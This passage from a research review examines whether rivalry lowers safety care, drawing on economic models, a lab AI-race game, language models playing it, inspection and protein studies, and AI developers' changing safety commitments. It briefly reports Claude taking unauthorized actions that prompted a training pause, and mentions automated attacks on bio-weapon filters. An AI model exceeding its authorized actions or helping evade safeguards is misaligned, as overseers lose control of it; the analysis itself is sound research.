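In the last row, the firms earn no more than they would if none had automated, while their workers have lost half their income.

No firm can escape this by holding back, because each firm's best choice is the same whatever the others do. For the same reason, a promise of joint restraint would not last. A tax of l(1 − 1/N) on each automated task, or 0.28 with five firms, would lead them to automate 35% of tasks. A universal basic income would not reduce automation, since it adds the same amount to a firm's sales whether or not the firm automates.

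The model has only one period, so strictly it concerns the amount of automation. Speed enters through η, the share of lost income that workers recover. If layoffs came slowly enough for workers to recover 80%, l would fall to 0.1. Five firms would then automate 68% of tasks when 60% would be best for them jointly, a gap of 8 percentage points instead of 28. If AI creates new work that pays better than the old, η rises above 1 and firms automate too little. At η = 1.2, five firms automate 72% of tasks when 80% would be best for them jointly.

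Much therefore depends on whether and how soon new kinds of work appear. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point out that workers in past waves of layoffs suffered large and lasting losses. The investment firm a16z argues, based on history, that mass job loss is unlikely, whereas the economist Anton Korinek, in a reply reported by Fortune (2026), expects that AI able to do everything people do would not lead to another Industrial Revolution. Employment studies cannot settle this yet, partly because, as Brookings notes, they track existing occupations.

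Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also assume that owners spend none of their profits in the industry, but they relax this assumption in an extension. If owners spent half their profits there, five firms would automate 58% of tasks instead of 63%, still well above 35%.

*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) also examines who owns the gains, using a model of households that save, own shares and move between skilled and unskilled work. In the model, automation lowers long-run consumption if it pushes people into unskilled work, makes old equipment obsolete and enriches a few owners. It raises consumption if productivity gains are strong and ownership is broad. Changing only the assumption about skills, so that AI helps people move into skilled work, also raises consumption substantially. Rough US data place the United States near the boundary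 between the good and bad scenarios. Because Bayraktar compares long-run states, the result is about who gains from automation and not about its pace.

Some economists object to the idea of a collapse in demand. Brian Albrecht, in *We don't need to just make up fantasy stories*, argues that an essay predicting a spiral of layoffs and falling spending leaves out prices, which fall when supply rises and so lead people to buy more. The objection applies only partly to Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model. Prices do fall in their model, and firms always sell everything they produce, so the apparent loss of demand is a loss of revenue, and buyers get as many goods as before. Their measure of surplus adds up incomes and profits in money and leaves out buyers' gain from lower prices. The criticism therefore weakens their claim that society as a whole is poorer more than their claim that firms hurt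 their own profits.

Alex Imas argues in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that the assumptions under which AI would shrink the economy are probably too extreme, but that displacement could still keep growth towards the low end of current forecasts. Giving people a stake in the growing share of income that goes to capital, for instance through a public wealth fund, would counteract this.

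Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, keep the link between wages and sales but find that firms may be able to recover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a design studio with a full team keeps 20 cents more of each dollar of sales than an automated studio, but pays $200,000 more a year in wages. The team is worth having if sales exceed $1 million. If every business in the region keeps its staff, the workers' spending might bring the studio $1.2 million in sales. If every business automates, the studio's sales might be $800,000. Both situations are stable, although all the firms earn more when they keep their staff.

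A temporary payment from automated firms to firms that keep their teams could move such a region back to the better outcome, which would then sustain itself. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, the tax must remain as long as workers do not recover their incomes. Local ownership of firms helps in their model but may not help in Banerjee and Wang's, because automated firms send more of their revenue to an AI supplier outside the region.

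Timing matters more directly here than in the one-period model. Firms reorganise at different dates, and each must guess whether its market will grow or shrink before it can reorganise again. From the same starting point, they may all rebuild their teams or all automate, depending on what they expect. Rebuilding a team requires spending on recruitment and training, so once too few teams are left, recovery is no longer worth the expense. A region that notices the problem after five years may be too late to fix it, even if it could have done so after two.

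Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest looking for industries where mass layoffs coincide with falling profits, because a cheaper technology would normally raise profits. They acknowledge that, as of March 2026, too few workers had been displaced to run this test.

### Institutions that keep their old pace

Retraining is one process that does not speed up when technology does. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) make the general argument in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. They expect AI to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade, and ask readers to imagine the last hundred years happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a deadline of even twenty-four hours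 would have led to a different and much riskier decision.

Speed does harm in these models because not everything accelerates equally. If it did, the same events would simply happen sooner. But people do not think, learn or negotiate ten times faster because their tools improve, and many institutions have fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to a century in which technology developed at its historical pace but everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

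This is a thought experiment and gives no estimate of harm. Its force also depends on how fast progress is, since a parliament can cope with a modest acceleration more easily than a tenfold one. MacAskill and Moorhouse are mostly concerned with much larger dangers, such as new weapons and the seizure of political power, but the mechanism would also apply to smaller harms such as lost jobs or bad information.

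Institutional schedules are easier to change than human brains. One of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples is the US Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on a Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it had to give at least 15 days' notice. A legislature could shorten that period. The delay was also harmful because it held back a useful vaccine, so a faster institution would have been better whatever the pace of technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that AI advisers might help people decide well under pressure, and they do not claim that rapid progress is worse overall.

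### Speed limits that respond to evidence

In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how a regulator should control a technology's pace when nobody yet knows whether it is harmful. People can learn by doing, because wider use reveals faults that a small trial would miss. They can also learn by waiting, because some effects take time to appear however many people use the product. For example, people would have to wait to find out whether years with a companion chatbot make children lonelier.

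Learning by waiting postpones any benefits, and learning through wider use is risky because, in the model, a firm can never scale the technology back. The firm also wants to go faster than society would like, either because it bears too little of the harm or because it would collect too much of the gain.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new system is as likely to be beneficial as harmful. If it is beneficial, it would do 10 units of good in each of the next two years, and if it is harmful, 12 units of harm. The firm gets all the benefit and bears a sixth of the harm. Waiting a year will produce evidence that is equally likely to raise the chance that the system is beneficial to 80% or lower it to 20%.

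| Rule | What the firm does | Expected value to society over two years |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | Releases at once | −2 |
| Permanent ban | Never releases | 0 |
| Fixed delay of one year | Releases after a year, whatever the evidence | −1 |
| Limit that lifts only on reassuring evidence | Releases after a year if the evidence is reassuring | 2.8 |

The fixed delay fails because the firm still expects to profit even when the evidence is worrying. The permanent ban gives up a benefit that the evidence could have shown was likely.

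Koh and Sanguanmoo call the last kind of rule an adaptive speed limit. At each date the regulator sets the maximum scale at the level it would choose if it were running the technology itself with the evidence available so far. The firm may choose any scale up to that maximum. They prove that this rule gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator does not know what the firm has learned privately or how far its interests differ from society's. In the model, the firm is always more willing to take risks than society is. If it still stays below the limit, it has probably seen bad news or expects to learn something useful, and society also gains from its restraint. The regulator therefore only needs to stop the firm from going too fast.

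They also show that the regulator would want to abandon any other rule with the same guarantee at some later date. This matters because a developer that expects the regulator to back down can wait.

The case for waiting depends on how much can be learned in the meantime and how much benefit is lost. Suppose the system in the example had an 80% chance of being beneficial from the start. Releasing it at once would be worth 11.2 over two years, while waiting a year would be worth at most 8, even if developers learned for certain whether it was beneficial. Over ten years, waiting a year for that certainty would be worth 72, compared with 56 for immediate release, because a harmful system that nobody can withdraw does damage every year. The argument is weaker if governments could restrict a chatbot or reverse a wave of automation.

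Time can also make a technology less dangerous. Koh and Sanguanmoo describe an extension in which harms become manageable as lawmakers write rules and researchers find technical fixes. They assume that managing the harms gets no easier, and may get harder, as the technology becomes more widely used. This version comes closest to a model in which speed itself does harm, since the same product would do less harm if it arrived later. In Levy Yeyati's model, time spent building retraining capacity would have a similar effect.

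Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. Their model assumes a single firm and a regulator that can enforce a speed limit. With several developers in different countries, a national limit might slow only the firms it covers, and workers elsewhere might lose their jobs as soon as they would have without it.

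## Experiments and industry studies on rivalry and care

Real people have scruples, misjudge risks and copy one another, so they might take more or less care than the models of rivalry predict. Some researchers have tested this by having volunteers play a simplified AI race for money. Others have measured the quality of work in fields such as biology and car inspection, where some people face much more competition than others doing the same job.

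### An AI race in the laboratory

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online volunteers, who each ran a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more that round, whatever the other player did. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

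Unsafe choices could lead to a setback at the end of the race. A player who chose Unsafe in every round had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group, and a player who did so in half the rounds had half that chance. Players who won or tied lost everything they had earned in the race if they suffered a setback. Losers faced no risk of one.

These rules give the following average earnings in a race of nine rounds:

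| How the two play | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe (each earns) | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe (each earns) | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| One plays Unsafe once, the other never (the first earns) | 109 | 103 | 99 |

At risk levels of 60% and 90%, two reckless players do much worse than two careful ones, as in the prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, they do no worse. But at all three levels, a player whose rival always plays Safe can win with a single Unsafe move, which earns 40 to 50 points more than staying Safe.

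Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered their hypotheses, putting them on public record before collecting the data. They expected people to play Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They also expected people's willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict Unsafe play. The results supported neither hypothesis. After the first round, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time, perhaps partly because the temptation differed little between them. People's choices between gambles did not predict Unsafe play.

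The researchers added the 10% group later, and it chose Unsafe 64% of the time. This is significantly more often than the other groups in a simple comparison, but the difference is not significant once the analysis accounts for nationality, age and sex. The groups played months apart and came from different populations. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, compared with 23% of the 60% group.

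After the preregistered tests failed, the researchers looked for patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 participants. The result in the paper's title comes from this exploratory analysis. The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. Players who were behind also chose Unsafe more often than players who were ahead, but only after rounds in which both players had chosen Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

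The finding about falling behind is fragile. Its p-value, the probability of a pattern at least this strong arising by chance if no real one existed, is 0.048 when the analysis includes each player's opening move and 0.113 when it does not, and researchers usually require a value below 0.05. The evidence for a link with the rival's last move is much stronger (p = 0.002), and the link fits earlier experiments on repeated prisoner's dilemmas, where many people copy their partner. But in the type of regression that Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline, the link is less than half as strong and falls just short of statistical significance. Part of the pattern may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start and neither was reacting to the other.

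Anyone who tries enough combinations of variables will find some that look significant by chance, so exploratory results are mainly useful for deciding what to test next. A follow-up experiment could have a computer play the rival and choose its moves at random. If people still answered Unsafe moves with Unsafe moves, the rival's behaviour would have to be the cause.

Even that would not test the first step directly, because every participant had a rival and there was no comparison group that developed the technology alone. The setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment does not show how much risk people would impose on strangers to win. They might be more careful out of conscience, or less careful because they would not suffer the harm themselves.

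Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 83%, compared with 56% for humans. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 almost always played Unsafe when the maximum risk was low and almost never when it was high. Only Claude Sonnet 5 clearly resembled the humans in depending mostly on the opponent's last move. The researchers also repeated the main regression on the human data and got almost identical results, which makes a calculation error unlikely but adds no new human evidence.

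The models' choices depended heavily on wording. When the prompt described the company's executive as very willing to take risks instead of very cautious, Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models also may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested a different, small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of questions about how a move changes the state of the race and 17% of questions about expected earnings.

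In races with three, four and five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time, so unsafe choices did not rise steadily with the number of rivals. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these figures are hard to interpret. A model's answer to a short prompt is also poor evidence about a company, where managers, engineers and lawyers debate a release for weeks.

### Work done in a hurry

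Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a shape gets most of the credit. Teams deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public database with objective measures of each structure's quality. Hill and Stein (2025) used these measures in *Race to the Bottom* to test whether competition lowers quality.

They first estimated how promising each project looked beforehand by predicting how often other scientists would cite the result, using facts such as how many papers already existed on the protein. Then they compared very promising projects (the 90th percentile) with unpromising ones (the 10th). The promising projects were 60% more likely to involve a race between teams. Scientists finished them more than two months (about 11%) sooner, and the resulting structures were 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows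 a bell curve, that is the difference between an average structure and one worse than three-quarters of the others.

Hill and Stein tested whether the structures of promising proteins were lower in quality because those proteins were harder to work on. Accounting for the size and complexity of each structure reduced the difference in quality by only a tenth. They also found that the same scientist did lower-quality work on promising projects than on others.

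A further check compared publicly funded consortia that work to fill gaps in the database with other scientists. Consortium members care less about being first, and only 19% of their structures appear in a journal, compared with 83% of other scientists' structures. As projects become more promising, quality falls less steeply in the consortia's work, which suggests that difficulty is not the whole explanation. The consortia also spend slightly longer on promising proteins, while other scientists spend less time on them.

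Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, randomly varying how much competition they perceived. Those who believed a project was very competitive reported faster work and fewer quality checks. The survey relies on researchers' own answers, and the database shows what scientists actually produced but without random assignment of competition. Their results agree, which makes the case stronger than either would alone.

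The stakes in these races are fairly modest. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that teams that lose a race are less likely to publish in a top journal and receive 21% fewer citations. People evidently cut corners even without the winner-takes-all stakes found in some of the models.

The damage was mostly temporary, since later teams solved the same structures again and recovered most of the lost quality. But improving a structure usually requires an entirely new experiment, which costs about $120,000, so it would have been cheaper for the first team to slow down. Hill and Stein estimate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 improving structures that others had rushed.

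A fixed deadline can create similar pressure without any rival. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects fees from drug companies and in return promises to decide 90% of new drug applications within ten months. In *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) examined whether drugs approved shortly before the deadline were less safe. They counted a drug as having a serious safety problem if it later left the market or had to carry a "black box" warning, the most prominent kind. At first they reported such problems for 14% of the drugs approved shortly before the deadline and 3% of the others.

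The FDA disputed this at once. The IN VIVO Blog's *FDA's Roadside Bombs and Insurgents* (2008) reported that Douglas Throckmorton, deputy director of the agency's drug centre, said it could not confirm the figures and that its own were "considerably different". According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, he also said that the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. If so, there would be few drugs approved at other times to compare them with.

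Carpenter later admitted to missing four or five black box warnings but said that the FDA had missed many as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that, after correction, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near the deadline had safety problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others. The gap is still large, but the percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few reclassifications could change the ratio considerably. The deadline also may not be the cause, because reviewers probably take longest over drugs with ambiguous data, and those drugs might have more safety problems however long the review lasted.

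The drug study is therefore weaker evidence than the protein study, and it concerns time pressure rather than rivalry. It is still relevant because a company that announces a launch date puts its testers under a deadline, whether or not a competitor prompted the announcement.

### Inspectors who depend on their customers

In New York State, private garages test whether cars meet emissions limits, for a fee that the state sets. They make more money from repairs and servicing, which can bring in thousands of dollars a year per car. A driver whose car fails is 11% less likely to return to the same garage the following year. Garages therefore have a reason to pass cars that exceed the limits, especially if a more lenient garage is nearby.

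*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied 28 million vehicle emissions tests at 11,423 stations between 2007 and 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a station's pass rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, from an average of 93%, so about one in every hundred cars that would have failed passed instead.

The effect is tiny, but several details suggest that it results from competition for customers. Stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, did not become more lenient when there were more stations nearby. Competition also had little effect on tests of luxury cars, whose owners rarely switch garages. New stations, which still had to build a customer base, were more lenient than established ones.

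A mechanic can erase a car's fault records by disconnecting the battery, but this also resets indicators that take a good deal of driving to recover. The state allowed two unset indicators on cars from before 2001 but only one on newer cars, so the trick was easier with older cars. Competition increased leniency more for these older cars, which is evidence that garages cheated this way.

A study of Chile may explain the small effect in New York. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, used over 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. About half of Chile's local inspection markets have only one firm, and the government decides when another may enter. When a competitor arrived, the share of cars passing the emissions test at the existing firm rose by about 5 percentage points from 90%, so the firm rejected about half as many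 cars as before. The rise began at least six months before the competitor opened, apparently because firms wanted to be known for easy passes by the time it arrived.

The effect was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. New York's garages already had many rivals, so Bennett and colleagues could measure only the effect of adding one more. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, where several firms compete, they also found almost no effect.

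The Chilean study also tests the second step, the claim that less care produces harm. Fine-particle pollution rose by about 20% in places where a competitor had entered. Firms became as lenient in safety checks as in emissions checks, with the pass rate rising by about 5 percentage points, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in traffic accidents. They suggest that drivers still learn about a worn brake during the inspection and then repair it or drive more carefully. Drivers have much less reason to repair an exhaust that mainly harms other people. However, accidents have many causes, so the study could have missed a small increase.

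American liver transplants are another case of less care without much harm. Bennett and colleagues cite research by their co-author Jason Snyder, who found that competing transplant centres exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list. The exaggerations largely cancelled out, and the net effect on patients' health was negligible.

Carmakers have behaved similarly to garages and transplant centres. Volkswagen fitted cars with devices that detected laboratory tests and changed how the car ran during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that compared carmakers' actual emissions with the competition they faced, measured by market share and by the number of similar models on sale. In the study's statistical models, fiercer competition was associated with more cheating.

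All these inspectors and carmakers were subject to legal limits that also applied to their competitors, so on paper they had shared standards. In *Discretion and manipulation by experts*, Pierce and Snyder studied a state that tightened its emissions limits for existing cars. More than half of the vehicles that should then have been at risk of failing passed immediately. A stricter rule achieves much less than it appears to if the people who apply it lose business by doing so.

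Stricter enforcement may not be enough. Chile already checks its inspection firms intensively and can take away their right to operate, but Barahona and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to detect when every firm does it, because none has an unusual pass rate. They recommend giving each local market to a single firm, chosen by competitive tender. They estimate that vehicle emissions in Santiago are 31% higher than they would be under that arrangement. An alternative is to have several firms, assign each driver to one, and tax drivers who switch.

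### Competition that improves quality

Competition also often improves products and services. Bennett and colleagues list research that found fuller stocks at car dealers and supermarkets with more competitors, better newspapers in larger markets, and improvements in punctual delivery and patients' health. However, other research found that factories and retailers held lower stocks under competition.

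English hospitals are a well-known example of rivalry improving care. Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, in *Death by Market Power* (2013), studied a 2006 National Health Service reform that let patients choose their hospital, while the government set the price of each treatment. Death rates fell more in areas where hospitals had more competitors, without extra spending. Because prices were fixed, a hospital could attract patients only by offering something they or their doctors valued.

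Fixed prices alone cannot explain the improvement, because New York State also set the fee for emissions tests, and firms in Chile had to charge the prices set in their contracts. When prices are fixed, firms cannot undercut one another by skimping on quality, so they compete on whatever else attracts customers, which may or may not be good for everyone else.

| Work | What attracts customers or credit | Who suffers if the work is poor | Effect of more competition |
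|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital treatment in England | A reputation for good care | Patients | Fewer deaths |
| Speed of car inspections in Chile | Shorter inspections | Drivers | Inspections 26% shorter |
| Emissions tests in Chile and New York | A pass | Everyone who breathes the air | More dirty cars pass |
| Protein structures | Publishing first | Scientists who rely on the structure | Lower quality |

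Two of the rows concern the same Chilean inspection stations. When a competitor arrived, inspections became faster and less honest. Drivers notice the speed, and the dishonesty does them no harm. Barahona and colleagues add that the changes may be connected, since a careless inspection takes less time.

The protein data suggest that making quality visible improves it only if the people who choose between competitors care about quality. Anyone can look up how good a structure is, but scientists still rushed because journals and colleagues reward the first team more than the most careful one.

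### How closely these cases resemble AI

Different parts of an AI developer's business resemble different rows of the table. A coding assistant is like hospital treatment because the buyer suffers from its mistakes and can switch providers. Competition should make such a product more reliable, which is consistent with the industry studies.

Safeguards against misuse are more like an emissions test, because fraudsters want them weak and other people bear the harm. Even honest users may dislike a cautious system, since they notice when it refuses a harmless request but don't see the frauds it prevents. The evidence from Chile and New York therefore suggests that competition would push developers towards more lenient safeguards.

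The race to release a new model has more in common with the protein race. In both, teams work in secret, attention goes to whoever is first, and extra weeks of testing improve the result. A developer can also fix some faults after release, as later biologists did with poor structures. But a flawed protein structure mainly wastes other scientists' time and money, whereas a flawed chatbot may give millions of people bad medical advice before the developer fixes it. Biologists also have agreed measures of a structure's quality, while nobody has a comparable score for chatbot safety, which makes it harder for customers to reward care and for regulators to require it.

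Leading AI companies are far more prominent than garages, and journalists and researchers examine their products closely. The companies have more to lose from a scandal, which may restrain them, but Volkswagen was also famous and had a valuable reputation, and it still cheated. Like carmakers, AI developers design the product and do much of the testing themselves.

The Chilean finding about numbers may matter for studies of the same effect in AI. Several companies already compete at the frontier, so adding or removing one might change little even if rivalry as a whole had greatly reduced care. A study that compared a year with five leading developers to a year with eight could find no effect for the same reason that the New York study found so little. The useful comparison would be with a developer that had no serious rival, but the industry no longer has one.

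The inspection studies apply most directly to outside auditors of AI systems. If developers can choose and pay their own auditor, a strict auditor risks losing clients to a lenient one, as a strict garage does. Bond-rating agencies face the same pressure because bond issuers pay for the ratings. Bennett and colleagues cite research in which ratings rose after a third agency entered the market. A regulator that required AI audits could reduce the problem by assigning an auditor to each developer, much as Barahona and colleagues propose for drivers and inspection stations.

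## How AI developers have behaved under competition

AI companies' behavior is more direct evidence for the first step than the behavior of garages or protein laboratories. But outsiders see only part of the companies' work, and most of what they see concerns catastrophic risks such as biological weapons.

### Shorter tests

In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4, released in 2023, but some had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI was about to release. The newspaper linked the cut to pressure to keep up with competitors. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous abilities only after two months.

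OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster, which is plausible up to a point. GPT-4 was a large advance, and OpenAI had to invent many of the tests for it. For o3, testers could reuse much of what they had built for o1, a similar model.

Anthropic has provided better evidence on automation. In February 2026 the company set a goal of finding ways around its own chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as the hundreds of outsiders it pays to do so through its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that an automated system met this goal in October, almost three months early. Such a system could shorten testing without making it less careful. However, Anthropic graded its own result, which covers one narrow kind of fault, and automation helps less with faults that nobody has thought to look for.

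Testers can also be rushed without pressure from a rival. Anthropic's first safety policy, from 2023, required tests for dangerous abilities every three months. A year later, Anthropic admitted that its latest round had finished three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. The tests may well have improved as a result, so less frequent testing does not necessarily mean less care.

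The pace of releases is even weaker evidence. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, was its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. At that pace the company cannot spend six months on each model in turn, but it can test several at once, and closely related models may share most of their tests and safeguards.

### Promises that depend on rivals

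Several developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the tests and safeguards they will apply as their models become more dangerous. These documents sometimes mention competitors. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, it wrote that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI said it would first confirm what the rival had done and conclude that weakening its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

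The same reasoning applies in the example of a firm whose rival will do the damage anyway. But a company that stays only slightly more careful than its least careful competitor may end up with very weak safeguards, and a third company with the same clause could then weaken its own.

OpenAI's framework defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 revision moved persuasion from the framework's tracked risks to other company policies. The framework, including its competitor clause, therefore does not cover most harms short of catastrophe.

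In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the commitment was in the company's original Responsible Scaling Policy but not in the third version. Firstpost reports that the company told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw little sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

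Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives the same reason. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company says this has not happened yet. It now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry, and writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

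An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to automate AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor will have one soon | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
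| Every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed the competitors' safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first commitment resembles the behaviour of the leader in Armstrong's race, who takes precautions only while well ahead. The second is conditional cooperation. Neither applies when several companies are close together and at least one has weak safeguards, which is when rivalry should reduce care the most. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances too, but this is a much weaker promise.

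These clauses may soon matter. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared in a filing with US securities regulators that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. It based the declaration on what it expects from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not itself meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this.

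The February revision is probably the best public evidence for the first step, because Anthropic loosened a safety commitment and named competition as a reason. But competition may not have been the only reason. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic wrote that it was increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed the threshold for AI research, and that the judgement was more subjective than the company would like. A company that cannot tell whether it has crossed a threshold has reason to abandon a rule that depends on it, even without rivals. A company also looks better if it blames competitors than if it admits that it would lose too much revenue by pausing.

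A weaker promise does not necessarily mean weaker safeguards. In the same policy, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse and to publishing a risk report every three to six months. It has also added external review of some reports. But it gave up a guarantee about the future, which matters most when keeping it would be expensive.

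Some revisions appear to have little to do with rivals. In May 2025, eight days before Anthropic first applied its stricter "ASL-3" protections, it stopped requiring its security to withstand sophisticated insiders. It explained that the weapons misuse it feared was more likely to involve many users getting around the filters than an employee stealing the model. The timing was convenient and the explanation is open to doubt, but Anthropic did not mention competition in it.

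### Scores from outside

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. Its staff collect public documents and companies' survey answers, and a panel of independent experts then gives each company letter grades in several domains. The December 2025 edition used 35 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

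| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C |
| xAI | D− | D | D |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | D | F | D |
| Meta | F | D | D |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | Not graded | D− |

Most of these grades rose during a year of intense competition, when they would probably have fallen if rivalry were steadily reducing care. However, the indicators and the panel changed between editions, and companies can earn credit for publishing policies and answering the survey. A framework can improve a company's grade even if a clause lets the company weaken its safeguards later. The December 2025 grades also came before Anthropic dropped its pause commitment.

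The companies with the most capable models got the best safety grades in December 2025. This fits the idea that companies take more risks when they are behind, though the evidence for that from the laboratory race was fragile. It fits equally well with the idea that leading companies can afford more safety staff.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, gives companies a point for each of 100 items they disclose, such as where their training data came from, how much computing power they used and how people use their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024 and then fell to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95 in the 2025 edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

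Part of the fall reflects new and harder questions, and the 2025 edition also graded some companies for the first time. If companies did disclose less, rivalry could be the reason, since information about data and computing power helps competitors. Copyright lawsuits are another possible reason, because a company that describes its training data also gives that information to potential plaintiffs.

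Both indexes cover more than catastrophic risk. The AI Safety Index has a domain for current harms, which includes how often models produce harmful output and how companies protect privacy. The transparency index scores companies on what they disclose about data workers, energy use and the model's effects on society. But a company can be very open about a harmful product, and neither index measures how many people have been hurt.

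### A six-week delay

The clearest evidence that a developer will slow down despite its rivals came on 30 November 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining of its next model. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The delay runs for at least six weeks, from November to January, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company would extend it if needed. Anthropic delayed the training to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend.

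Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. An incident did prompt an earlier pause, which Mills and Sabin (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. A company that stops before an accident is giving something up, whereas stopping after one may only be an attempt to limit the damage.

How much Anthropic gave up by pausing pretraining for six weeks is hard to determine. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter on that post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time refining them anyway. The staff transfers are harder to dismiss as coincidence. *Anthropic hits pause on the release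 of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a disaster. But the rise may have had nothing to do with safety, because rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption.

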